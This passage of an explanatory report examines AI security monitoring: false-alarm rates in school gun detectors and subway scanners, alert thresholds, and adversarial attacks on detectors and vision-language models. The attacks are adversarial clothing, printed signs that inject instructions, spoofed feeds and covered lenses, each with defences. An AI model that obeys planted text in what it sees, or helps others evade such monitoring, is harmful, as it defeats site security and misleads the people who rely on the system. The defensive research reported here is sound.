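The county's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, went too far in the other direction when she told CBS News that the program "did what it was supposed to do" at Kenwood, which was to prompt people to look. Omnilert did design the alert as a request for review. But if an alert means only that someone should look, no alert can be false, and the district can't tell a good detector from a bad one. The useful measure is how many alerts staff must review for each real weapon they find.

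The two figures also suggest that if the software had called the police on every flag, it would have made more than 2,500 calls for each one that was necessary. If 4 percent of the initial flags reached the schools, every 1,000 forwarded alerts began as about 25,000 flags, and fewer than ten of those needed the police. On Engel's count of 12 forwarded alerts a day, the software would be flagging about 300 objects a day. Sending police to each would mean almost two armed visits to every school every day.

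People prevented nearly all of that through Omnilert's monitoring service, which cost the district $560,000 a year. The inspector general's 96 percent measures how much the monitoring removed, so it would also count any real gun that a reviewer wrongly dismissed.

### The missed handgun at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student took a pistol into the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and fired ten shots in 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded another student and then shot himself. Omnilert's system was running at the school and raised no alert before the shooting.

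Omnilert and the school district have given three explanations for why the system did not detect the gun. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said at the time that the gun was not visible from where the cameras were, and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system", as Futurism reports. The company's marketing chief later said in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) that the student didn't brandish the gun in view of "cameras running visual gun detection", and that Omnilert now recommends turning detection on for every eligible camera. This leaves open whether a camera without the software filmed the gun. A district spokesperson said that the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read", according to a legal complaint quoted in NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting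 sues gun detection company*, which suggests the gun was in view but too small in the picture.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If no camera had a view of the gun, the school needed more cameras or another kind of sensor. If a camera without the software filmed it, the school needed to change a setting or buy more licences. If the gun was too far away, the school needed closer or sharper cameras. The complaint, as quoted in NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*, lists camera placement, distance, angle, lighting and visibility as limits that Omnilert knew or should have known about, but no court has ruled on that allegation.

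Fraser's distinction matters to an engineer who wants to know whether the detector failed, but it is little use to a school. From the school's side, an armed student came in and no alert followed, so the system missed him. The chance that the whole system reports a gun is roughly

v × s × r

where v is the chance that the gun appears clearly to a camera running the software, s is the chance that the detector then recognizes it, and r is the chance that a reviewer agrees. If s and r are both 95 percent but v is only 50 percent, the system reports 45 percent of guns. Improving the detector to 99 percent raises that to 47 percent, while raising v to 70 percent by adding or moving cameras raises it to 63 percent. A seller who advertises only s can truthfully claim 95 percent for a system that misses more than half the guns.

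Likewise, an agent at the dealership may recognize people on camera very well and still miss a thief who stays between the last row of trucks and the fence, where no camera has a clear view.

An alert must also come early enough to help. Undark describes a ZeroEyes process said to take less than five seconds from capturing an image to validating it and sending officers. If a gun first comes into view when the shooting starts, and the shots come as fast as they did at Antioch, the shooter will have fired about three times after five seconds, and no officer will have arrived. The system is more useful when someone first carries a gun openly across a car park. David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, doubts that faster alerts address the main problem. Futurism reports that he told Ars Technica he had never seen a school shooting "where there was a lack of notification".

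### Evolv's scanners on the New York subway

A camera can't detect a pistol under a coat, so some sites screen people at the door. Days after the shooting, Nashville's school district installed scanners at Antioch made by Evolv, a Massachusetts company. People walk between two sensor posts without emptying their pockets, and software checks for concealed weapons.

New York City tried Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for about a month in summer 2024. According to figures the police released that October, 2,749 scans produced 118 false positives and found 12 knives and no guns. The police didn't say how many of the knives were illegal to carry.

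If all 12 knives count as real finds, the scanners wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of the passengers who had no weapon, and precision was about 9 percent. That false-positive rate is more than 400 times the imaginary dealership detector's, yet precision is ten times as high because the base rate is much higher. About one scan in 230 turned up a knife, while only one event in a million at the dealership was a threat. If the police had been looking only for guns, all 130 alerts would have been false.

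Each false alarm also took time, because an officer had to stop a passenger and search for a weapon that wasn't there. At the same rate, scanning a million passengers would lead to about 43,000 such stops. The published counts can't be used to calculate sensitivity, the share of weapons detected, because they don't include weapons that passed through without an alert. Measuring it would have required searching people the scanners had cleared, or sending testers through with hidden weapons.

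Evolv's scanners have missed weapons. In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through them in his backpack and later stabbed a classmate, and the district went back to ordinary metal detectors. The scanners have also found real guns, including a loaded one in a student's backpack in January 2025, according to Undark. They are designed to catch hidden weapons at a guarded entrance, so they don't help when a student uses a side door, or on a dealership's open lot, which has no entrance that everyone must pass through.

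### How the threshold trades one error for the other

Raising the threshold for an alert removes false alerts but loses some real ones, and lowering it does the opposite.

To put numbers on the trade, suppose that the scores of harmless events follow a bell curve and the scores of real threats follow another, equally wide but centred higher. The curves overlap a little, so no threshold separates them perfectly. If the distance between them gives the dealership's detector its 95 percent sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, other thresholds give these results:

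| False-positive rate | False alerts | Threats missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 a day | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1 a day | 5% | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 1 every 10 days | 14% | 8% |
| 0.0001% | 1 every 100 days | 27% | 42% |

Real scores won't follow such tidy curves, but tuning any detector to give fewer false alerts makes it miss more threats. In this example, going from one false alert a day to one every ten days means missing about nine more threats in every 100. The dealership has a threat only once every 100 days, so that is one extra miss in a little over three years, and about 1,000 fewer false alerts over the same period.

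Whether catching one more gun is worth 1,000 false alerts depends on what happens after each alert. If a person spends a minute checking each one, the work takes about 17 hours, and a school would surely accept that. But sending armed officers to each one would lead to 1,000 encounters like the one at Kenwood.

Omnilert has chosen a low threshold. The company told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". That is reasonable if the reviewers are reliable and nobody acts on an alert after it is cancelled, but it would be a terrible choice for an agent that called the police by itself.

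A stricter threshold might not have prevented the Kenwood alert either. Matthews reports that the students' lawsuit alleges the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. If so, only a threshold above 90 percent would have excluded that image, and the system would then have missed every real gun that scored lower, perhaps because it was small, dark or half hidden by a hand.

Changing the threshold also can't fix the problem at Antioch if no working camera had a view of the gun, because the software can't score an object that never appears in the picture. To reduce both kinds of error at once, a site has to give the software better evidence, for example with a closer camera or more light, or use a model that separates threats from harmless events more clearly.

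### What a 90 percent reduction could mean

Hakimo advertises a "90% reduction in false and irrelevant alerts" for AI Operator, but the company's listing on G2, a software review site, gives a 75 to 85 percent reduction in nuisance alarms. Out of 1,000 unwanted alerts, a 90 percent reduction would leave staff 100 to review, while a 75 percent reduction would leave 250. Hakimo may have measured different customers or different kinds of alert, but neither page explains how the figure was calculated.

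A claimed reduction in false alarms depends most on the system used for comparison. Hakimo's product page contrasts AI Operator with "basic motion detection", which reacts to rain, headlights and cats. Suppose that motion detection gives a site 1,000 false alerts a week, that an ordinary person detector would cut them to 200, and that the agent cuts them to 100. The seller can truthfully advertise a 90 percent reduction, but a customer who already has the person detector would get a 50 percent reduction. A site with broken door sensors could get a large reduction from any software that ignored them, or from repairing them.

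A large reduction in false alarms can also leave mostly false alerts. By Sampson's estimate, up to 98 percent of US alarm calls are false. If a site has 1,000 alarms, of which 20 are real, removing 90 percent of the false ones leaves 98 false alarms. Even if the agent keeps all 20 real alarms, only 17 percent of the alarms that reach staff will be real. With a 75 percent reduction, less than 8 percent will be. Either would be a great improvement on 2 percent, but Hakimo also promises on its product page that "only real threats remain", which doesn't follow from a 90 percent reduction.

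False-alarm figures also depend on who decides which alerts were false. If a seller counts an alarm as false because the agent closed it, the only evidence is the agent's own judgment. An outside test is better, but only if it is independent of the seller. Evolv promoted a "fully independent" report that rated its scanners highly at finding knives. Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors* (2023) reports that Evolv had paid for the report and that its executives were allowed to edit findings of poor performance on knives. It credits the trade publication IPVM with the discovery. In a 2024 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims about its products.

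Counts of successes are also hard to judge. ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but that total combines real guns with fake ones. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that a system in one school district identified six real firearms. That is a real benefit and good evidence that such systems can work outside a laboratory. To know how well the system works, a buyer would also need to know how many guns it missed and how many false alerts staff reviewed to find the six. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a 2024 paper on visual gun detection, told Undark that the algorithms perform well scientifically but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in real use.

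The number of real events the software discarded is the figure most often missing. An agent that discarded 90 percent of all alarms at random would remove 90 percent of the false ones, but also 90 percent of the real ones. Suppose two products each remove 882 of the 980 false alarms in the example, but the first keeps 19 of the 20 real alarms and the second keeps only ten. Both sellers can advertise the same 90 percent reduction in false alarms. Staff see 117 alarms with the first product and 108 with the second, so they may prefer the second because it gives them slightly less work, even though it misses nine more real alarms.

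## Attacks through what the camera sees

Attackers cause some of an agent's mistakes deliberately. A thief who knows that software watches the dealership may try to hide from the detector, mislead the VLM or tamper with the camera. An adversarial input is an object, pattern, text or signal designed to make a model misinterpret a scene. Some adversarial inputs take a good deal of machine-learning work to design, while others are just a sentence on a sheet of paper. Putting tape over the lens requires no knowledge of the software.

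### What an attacker may want

| Aim | Possible means | What the attacker needs to know | What access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go unseen | Patterned clothing, a blocked lens, a replayed recording | How similar detectors behave, where the cameras are, or how to log in to them | To walk past the camera, reach it, or get into its network |
| Be judged harmless | A uniform, a sign in the scene | Who normally visits the site, or roughly what the VLM has to decide | To be in view |
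| Turn the response on someone else | A prop or text near that person | What the site treats as a threat | To place something in view |
| Exhaust the system | Repeated harmless triggers | What sets off an alert | To come near a sensor |

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each change to a picture will affect its output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit pictures and see the model's outputs. People who design patterns to fool detectors often combine the two. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes an attacker who designs a pattern with full knowledge of one detector and expects it to work on others they have never examined. This assumption is realistic because many detectors are free to download, and NVIDIA publishes the name of the one in its building-security design.

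Flooding the system with harmless alerts takes the least skill. If a reviewer spends a minute on each alert, someone who causes 60 an hour occupies that reviewer completely. The flood can also leave the VLM with a growing backlog of clips to check. Operators will be tempted to raise the alert threshold, which makes the system miss more real threats. Even without a flood, two false alarms in a year can weaken the police response under a rule like the one in Los Angeles.

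### Why a printed pattern can hide a person

A detector reports a person only where a bounding box's confidence score passes a threshold, often about 0.5. The score depends on the whole area of the box, so the detector can miss a man whose face and legs are clearly visible if something else in the box lowers the score below the threshold.

A simplified detector shows how this can happen. Suppose it adds up evidence from small areas of the picture, and a man's head, limbs and outline contribute +3, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence. The areas covered by an ordinary shirt each raise or lower the total slightly, and mostly cancel out. If a printed patch covers 100 of those areas with a pattern chosen so that each contributes −0.05, together they lower the total by 5, to −2, and the confidence falls to 12 percent. Each area of the patch has only a small effect, but they all lower the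 total, which almost never happens by chance.

Real detectors do more than add, but training makes them sensitive in the same way. Training adjusts a detector's numbers until it gives the right answers for its training pictures. An attacker uses a computer to adjust the pattern until the answers are wrong, without changing the detector. People aren't fooled by the pattern, because they don't recognise each other by adding up evidence from a patch of cloth.

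In 2019, Thys and colleagues published a printed patch, now usually called AdvPatch, that a person could hold in front of the body on a piece of cardboard. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes it as the first attack on person detection and traces what came next. Researchers moved the patches onto T-shirts, then tiled the pattern over whole garments so that it would work from every direction, and later made it look like ordinary camouflage.

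### Recent tests of patches and clothing

The 2019 method still works on much newer detectors, at least in stored photographs. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, TriPatch, which also disturbs where the detector places its boxes and how it discards duplicates. They pasted patches onto people in a standard set of pedestrian photographs. They counted each detector's findings on the unaltered photographs as correct, so every detector started with an average precision of 100 percent.

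| Detector | Average precision with the 2019 method | Average precision with TriPatch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| YOLOv5 | 13.4% | 6.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 16.2% | 7.4% |
| YOLOv9 | 15.8% | 7.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.4% | 28.4% |

When Yan and colleagues designed a TriPatch for one detector and tested it on another, the second detector's average precision was below 45 percent in every pairing. They don't give a score for a blank square of the same size, so part of the drop may come from just covering the body. Covering the body can't explain the whole drop, because the weakest method in their comparison left average precision between 49 and 64 percent.

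The paper's measurements with a printed patch are much weaker evidence about a car lot. Volunteers wore a patch 24 centimetres square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the wearer faced the camera. The paper calls 1.5 metres "far-range", but a camera on a pole at the dealership may be 30 metres away. If a man of average height is 100 pixels tall in the picture, the patch on his chest is about 14 pixels wide, and much of its detail is lost. The trials didn't vary the lighting, although the volunteers also gave demonstrations in offices, corridors and cluttered places.

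Full clothing should work better at a distance because it gives the attacker more area. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports an average success rate of 86.2 percent across several detectors for camouflage built from small tiles. That figure appears to come from computer-rendered scenes. The researchers then made the clothes and tested them, varying the distance, angle and background.

An attacker also has to stay hidden for as long as he is in view. If a pattern hid its wearer in 95 percent of frames, a detector running on 30 frames a second would still find him in about 15 of the 300 frames from a ten-second walk. Whether that raises an alert depends on how many detections the tracker and the site's rule require. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) designed shirts, trousers and hats to lower the detector's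 confidence throughout a walking video. They report that printed versions worked reliably indoors and outdoors.

A camera's night mode does not prevent these attacks. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes clothing with a hidden pattern that appears within 50 seconds of activation. The clothing evades visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time. In an outdoor street test, the detector missed the wearer but recognized the people around him.

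### Text that a VLM treats as an instruction

A VLM can read text in an image, which gives it a weakness that an ordinary detector doesn't have. It converts both its written instructions and the picture into lists of numbers and passes them to the same language model. Nothing in that process firmly separates instructions from evidence, so the model may follow an instruction written on a sign in the picture. This is called visual prompt injection. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists video surveillance among the uses of the models that these attacks affect.

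Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, measured how often this happens when a model plans a robot arm's movements. The task was to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. The researchers put one of 20 printed notes, or a harmless one wishing the reader a nice day, on the table, photographed the scene from above and asked three VLMs what the robot should do. With three table layouts, three wordings of the task and ten repeats, this came to 5,670 trials.

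The notes redirected GPT-4o in 27.0 percent of attack trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4 percent and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0 percent. The harmless note never redirected them. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but those that claimed the authority of a system, an operator or a safety rule worked on GPT-4o in 57 to 80 percent of trials, depending on how the researchers worded the task.

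More detailed instructions made some attacks easier. Notes that proposed a different sorting rule always failed when the task named only a destination. When the task spelled out the full sorting rule, such notes succeeded in 38 percent of trials with Gemini and 20 percent with GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the notes something to replace. A site's response protocol also consists of explicit rules, so making it more detailed may not protect the site as much as its manager expects.

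The models detected the conflict. In 99.9 percent of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note, for example by stating that an operator's override took priority. The researchers attribute Qwen's low rate mainly to its attending less to text in the scene, and they warn that a more conspicuous note might succeed more often. The models are no longer the newest, and the experiment tested only the planning step, without moving a robot. Security agents also use a VLM for that step.

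### Signs that redirect robots and drones

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for signs that would work on many pictures of a scene instead of one. They assumed a black-box attacker who could query the VLM and knew its task and standing instructions. An attacker could learn much of that information if a security company kept NVIDIA's suggested prompts unchanged.

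The table gives the share of pictures for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. In the first three rows, the search for a sign did not use the test pictures.

| Task | GPT-4o, without / with sign | InternVL2.5 8B, without / with sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a safe roof for a drone | 0% / 71% | 22% / 52% |
| Find a particular police car from a drone | 0% / 91% | 15% / 67% |
| Choose a car's next action | 2% / 82% | 33% / 51% |
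| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle ahead | 4% / 88% | 17% / 54% |
| Small robot car, sign beside its path | 4% / 93% | 17% / 42% |

The tests in the last two rows used printed signs and the robot's own camera, in good and poor light. In one case, GPT-4o's reasoning included the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, but its output still recommended moving forward because the sign suggested it was safe. In a simulated flight, a sign diverted the drone to a debris-strewn roof in 92 percent of runs, though it always chose the clear roof when there was no sign.

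The police-car task is the closest to a security agent's work. The tracking software, CloudTrack, uses Grounding DINO to find cars and a VLM to check which one fits a description, much like NVIDIA's general design. Lettering on an ordinary car was enough to make the VLM accept it as the patrol car. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 87 percent of the time with plain black-and-white text and 92 percent when the computer also chose the colours. Optimizing the colours made a larger difference for the drone choosing a roof, raising the success rate from about 26 to 73 percent.

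A human guard might also believe lettering on the side of a car, but unlike a VLM, he wouldn't take a placard as a change to his orders. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also redirected the driving model, so people standing near a sign may not understand it.

### When the agent should obey a sign

Simply telling the agent to disregard all writing would make it miss signs that deserve attention. Suppose the dealership closes its service bay after a solvent leak and posts a warning. An agent whose protocol is to order people back into the building should take that warning into account. But a thief could post an identical sign to keep the agent from reacting to an empty bay. The words and even the pixels may be the same, and only the sign's origin and circumstances differ.

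*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem trust boundary confusion. In computer security, a trust boundary separates inputs a system may obey from data it should only process. A VLM receives real and planted warnings through the same camera, so it has no such boundary within the picture. It can fail by ignoring a real warning or by obeying a planted one.

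Earlier experiments mostly tested only whether models obeyed misleading signs. Chang and colleagues built a test that also counts how often models ignore helpful ones. Each case had a picture, a user's instruction and a line of added text that was either helpful or misleading. In one setting the model edited images, and a helpful text might be a copyright warning. In the other it planned a household robot's actions, and a helpful text might warn that a microwave was out of use. Misleading texts asked for harmful actions or for a different task. The main evaluation used 250 image-editing cases and 100 household cases. The researchers counted an added text as successful if the model's plan was closer to what the text called for than to the user's instruction.

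They first checked that the models could read the text, and most detected it more than 80 percent of the time. The main comparison of seven models gave these results, with and without the mitigation that the paper proposes:

| Model | Followed misleading text | Heeded helpful text | Followed misleading text, with mitigation | Heeded helpful text, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
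| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

No attack succeeded against GPT-5 or DeepSeek, but without the mitigation they also ignored nearly every legitimate warning, so their resistance comes from disregarding the text. A test that counted only successful attacks would miss this and rank them first. The paper states that most models responded more readily to misleading text than to helpful text, but its table shows the opposite for every model except Claude. The statement may be based on the household scenes, where the researchers found the models most vulnerable.

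These rates are for plain text in a corner of the picture. More insistent wording raised the average success rate of misleading text against GPT-4o from 7.8 to 28.7 percent. Adding still more warnings and symbols lowered the rate to 4.7 percent, apparently because the model lost track of the instruction.

The mitigation calls the VLM three times. An observation step lists all text and symbols in the picture. A judgement step compares that list with the user's instruction and with safety rules for the setting, then labels the text helpful or misleading. A planning step acts on that label.

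Both added steps matter. When Chang and colleagues used the observation step alone, the rate at which Gemini followed misleading text rose from 5.5 to 36.0 percent, and Claude's rose from 11.5 to 29.1 percent. A security company that asks its VLM to transcribe all visible text, perhaps to make reports more complete, could make the agent easier to mislead. A simple filter that removed all embedded text stopped the models from following misleading text, but also from responding to helpful text.

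The mitigation is promising, but a security company shouldn't copy it unchanged. If the judgement step labels a text helpful, the planning step follows that text instead of the user's instruction. In a security agent, one wrong verdict would let a planted sign replace the response protocol. A safer version would let a sign prompt extra caution, such as calling a person, but never cancel a rule or close an alarm. The dealership could also give the software a list of its own signs and their locations, which would provide some of the evidence of a sign's origin that the picture lacks.

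The mitigation did much worse against subtle noise spread across a whole image and computed with full access to the model. The noise misled a Qwen-based agent in 85 to 94 percent of cases without protection and 34 to 56 percent with it. Ordinary JPEG compression cut the rate to between 3 and 8 percent. An attacker who can change every pixel this way usually has access to the digital image already, so for a camera on a pole this is more a network security problem than a problem of signs placed in its view. Evidence from physical settings is limited to case studies, which show that the mitigation can work outside a data set but not how often it does. In one, the unprotected robot arm ignored a handwritten wet-paint warning and planned to move a toy, while the protected version raised an alert.

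### Uniforms, props and covered lenses

Most intruders won't need any of this research, because a man in a reflective vest who carries a clipboard and walks slowly can look like a contractor to a guard or a VLM. NVIDIA suggests asking the model whether people showed proof of authorization, but a model that judges only by appearance may count a printed card on a lanyard as proof. The remedy is to check for authorization using something the intruder doesn't control, such as the badge reader or a list of expected visitors.

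Attackers can also use props to trigger false alerts. The system at Kenwood High School mistook a hand and a bag of crisps for a gun when nobody was trying to fool it. Such an alert would be easier to cause on purpose than by accident. The harm depends mostly on whether a person checks the alert before anyone calls the police.

A blocked lens is especially dangerous when software reports only what it recognises, because a camera that has been covered or turned towards a wall produces the same record as a quiet night. Software can catch the crude cases by checking whether the picture has suddenly gone dark, become blurred or lost its usual background. It should then report that the camera has no view, rather than that there is no threat. Gradual changes are harder to handle, because dirt, fog and growing branches also reduce the view. An agent that raises an alarm for each of them gives an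 attacker another way to exhaust the staff.

### Replayed and altered feeds

An intruder who gets into the camera network, perhaps with a stolen password or through a recorder that nobody has updated, can change the video without touching the scene. If he replaces the live feed with old footage of an empty lot, the detector and the VLM can work perfectly and still be wrong about what is there now. A better model doesn't help, because the footage it receives really does show an empty lot.

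The defences come from ordinary computer security. Each camera can attach a digital signature and a time to its video, so the receiving software can reject a recording that someone has substituted along the way. This fails if the attacker controls the camera. Many agents control lights, so they could also test the feed by switching on a floodlight at an unpredictable moment and checking that the picture brightens. An old recording wouldn't show the change. The test would be cheap at a site that already has the lights, but daylight would make the change harder to see, and an attacker able to alter live video could imitate it.

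An attacker who took over the agent's account would be a worse threat than one who fooled the agent with a false image. The attacker could do whatever the agent can, such as close alarms, speak to people and request help, without having to deceive a model first.

### How well the defences hold up

A second model helps only if it receives images that the first one failed to flag. In the usual chain, clothing that defeats the detector also keeps the clip from reaching the VLM. A site could send the VLM one frame per camera each minute, whether or not the detector flags anything. For the company with 500 cameras in the earlier example, this would add about eight frames a second to the 67 that the VLM already processes. A man in view for 40 seconds would appear in a sampled frame about two times out of three.

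How much a different model helps depends on the attack. The noise that Chang and colleagues computed for Qwen succeeded on it up to 94 percent of the time, but at most 1.3 percent of the time on GPT-4o. In tests by Yan and colleagues, patches made for one person detector still seriously degraded other detectors. A different model helps even less against text, because all VLMs can read, and two VLMs can make correlated errors simply because they both read the same sign. Two of the notes that Samarakoon and colleagues tried succeeded in 80 and 67 percent of trials on average across their three models.

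Using several cameras protects well against a patch worn on the chest, because a camera behind the wearer doesn't see the patch. It helps less against clothing with a pattern all the way round. A second camera also protects against a blocked lens if each camera has the other in view. These protections fail if an attacker can open every feed with one stolen password.

Some defences try to remove the pattern from the picture before the detector processes it. Because researchers had developed many of these defences for small patches, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested several of them against clothes covered in an adversarial pattern. One set of clothes defeated more than one defence. A seller's claim that a product resists "adversarial patches" therefore needs to state the size of the patches.

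Sensors that don't form pictures, such as door contacts and radar, avoid many of these problems because printed signs and shirts don't affect them. A thermal camera is a weaker alternative because it still sends an image to a detector, and clothing can be made to fool both thermal and ordinary cameras. But motion sensors bring back the false alarms that the agent was supposed to remove. If a person had to review every sensor signal that came with an empty picture, foxes and loose panels would soon fill the queue. Reviewing these mismatches is more useful for an internal door, which almost nothing except a person can open. If the door opens and the picture is empty, that is good evidence that something is wrong with the camera.

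The strongest measured defence against planted text is to cover it before the VLM receives the picture. When Samarakoon and colleagues used software to find and cover text, no attack succeeded in 5,400 trials. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene was less reliable, with attacks still succeeding 6.7 percent of the time on GPT-4o, 0.3 percent on Gemini and never on Qwen. When the same model was asked to check the plan in a separate call, the success rates were 4.1, 2.9 and 0 percent respectively. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of smart glasses, reports that defences applied to the picture or to the model's internal representation of it reduce attack success.

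Covering text did no harm to the sorting task, which never required reading, but a security agent may need to read number plates, the name on a delivery van and real warning signs. Burbano and colleagues similarly object to removing text from robots' view, since a self-driving car has to understand a road worker's sign. One compromise is to have a separate program read number plates and names into labelled fields, and to cover the text in the picture sent to the VLM that makes the decision. The VLM should be less likely to treat a plate number as an instruction if it arrives in a field marked "plate", though this would still need testing.

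Successful attacks nearly always appeared in the model's reasoning, so another simple check would be for software to look for any decision whose stated reason mentions text in the scene and send it to a person. This might catch many planted notes, but it works only if the model's explanations keep mentioning the text that influenced its decisions. An attacker who knew of the check could look for text that changes the decision without appearing in the explanation. Each additional check also takes time, though a few extra seconds matter much less at a dealership than where milliseconds count. In those settings, a delay can make a correct decision useless, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots controlled by such models.

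Limits on what the agent can do work even when nobody notices the attack. If the agent's account has no permission to unlock doors, no sign can make it unlock one. Ordinary software can also forbid combinations such as closing an alarm while a door sensor still shows the door open. But these limits don't help against an attacker who wants the agent to do nothing, such as a thief who wears patterned clothing so that no alert appears. A limit on the number of alarms may even help an attacker, who can set off harmless ones until the software stops passing them on.

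### What remains untested on security products

The experiments by Yan, Samarakoon, Burbano, Chang and their colleagues tested detectors and general-purpose VLMs, not the commercial agents from Hakimo, LVT, Verkada or RAD, so the attack success rates may not apply to those products. A product might resist attacks better because it combines many frames, uses badge records or keeps its prompts secret. It might also do worse if it runs on a site's own hardware, because models small enough for that are close in size to InternVL2.5 8B, which followed printed signs in about half of the robot-car pictures.

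Li and colleagues list defences that work under physical conditions among the field's open problems, and the six areas of use their survey examines don't include building security. For a car lot, the missing measurements include how often patterned clothing hides a walking person at 10, 20 and 40 metres, in daylight and under infrared light, after the camera has compressed the video. A test of text attacks would have to place signs at those distances and count how often the agent closes an alarm or withholds a warning, and how often it ignores a genuine hazard notice. Such tests could be a condition of giving an agent control. They would also need to include the man with the clipboard, because that test costs almost nothing and he is more likely to turn up than a thief in computer-designed camouflage.

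## Why human review can fail to stop a wrong response

Most remedies for an agent's errors, including those an attacker causes deliberately, end with a person checking the doubtful case. The false alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County shows that this remedy can fail even when the reviewers are right. Three of the people responsible for the final check cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes later.

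### The evening of 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting outside the school with three friends for a ride home after football practice. He was holding a bag of Doritos with "two hands and one finger out", he said in an interview in ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025). Omnilert's software flagged the bag as a possible gun. The company's monitoring staff verified the image and forwarded it to the school district within seconds, according to a spokesperson's statement in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*.

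The official times for what followed come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer who works with the school), who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
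| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Under the district's rules, only its safety department validates or cancels alerts and notifies the police. Other staff receive alerts "for awareness purposes". The principal was therefore not a reviewer, although she had the alert and could easily reach the police.

Officers pointed guns at Allen, made him kneel, and handcuffed and searched him before they found the bag on the ground. Accounts differ on how officers treated his friends. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that police detained all four teenagers and searched one, while the students allege that officers handcuffed and searched all four.

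The students sued in November 2026. Their complaint fills some gaps in the official timeline, but no court has ruled on it. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, they allege that the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, took a screenshot and sent it to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. They say the dispatch came at 7:21. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports that they also allege the responding officers had the picture but didn't review it before drawing their guns.

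The students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, but the district says she didn't know about it. A clearer display would help someone who missed a cancellation, but someone who saw it and disagreed would need a clear rule about who makes the final decision.

### How the cancellation got lost

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and the findings support the district's account. The Banner reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could cause someone to miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation message only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to the police, who told her that officers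 had cleared the grounds.

The image showed an unidentified item sticking out slightly beyond the student's fingers, at a slight angle, near his hip or pocket. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025). A reviewer would naturally enlarge such a picture, and enlarging it made the cancellation easier to miss.

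Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that everyone who received the alert also received notice of the cancellation. That statement and the principal's account can both be true, because a delivered message may go unread.

The inspector general counted 15 recipients, five from the school system and ten from the police department. If each independently had a 2 percent chance of missing a cancellation, the chance that at least one would miss it is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 percent. With three recipients, it would be 6 percent. The risk of a wrong response is much lower than these figures, because most people who miss a cancellation will do nothing. But the district receives thousands of alerts. The students' lawyer puts the number at 12 a day. At that rate, police would respond to a cancelled alert about once a year even if they responded to only one in 4,000 of them.

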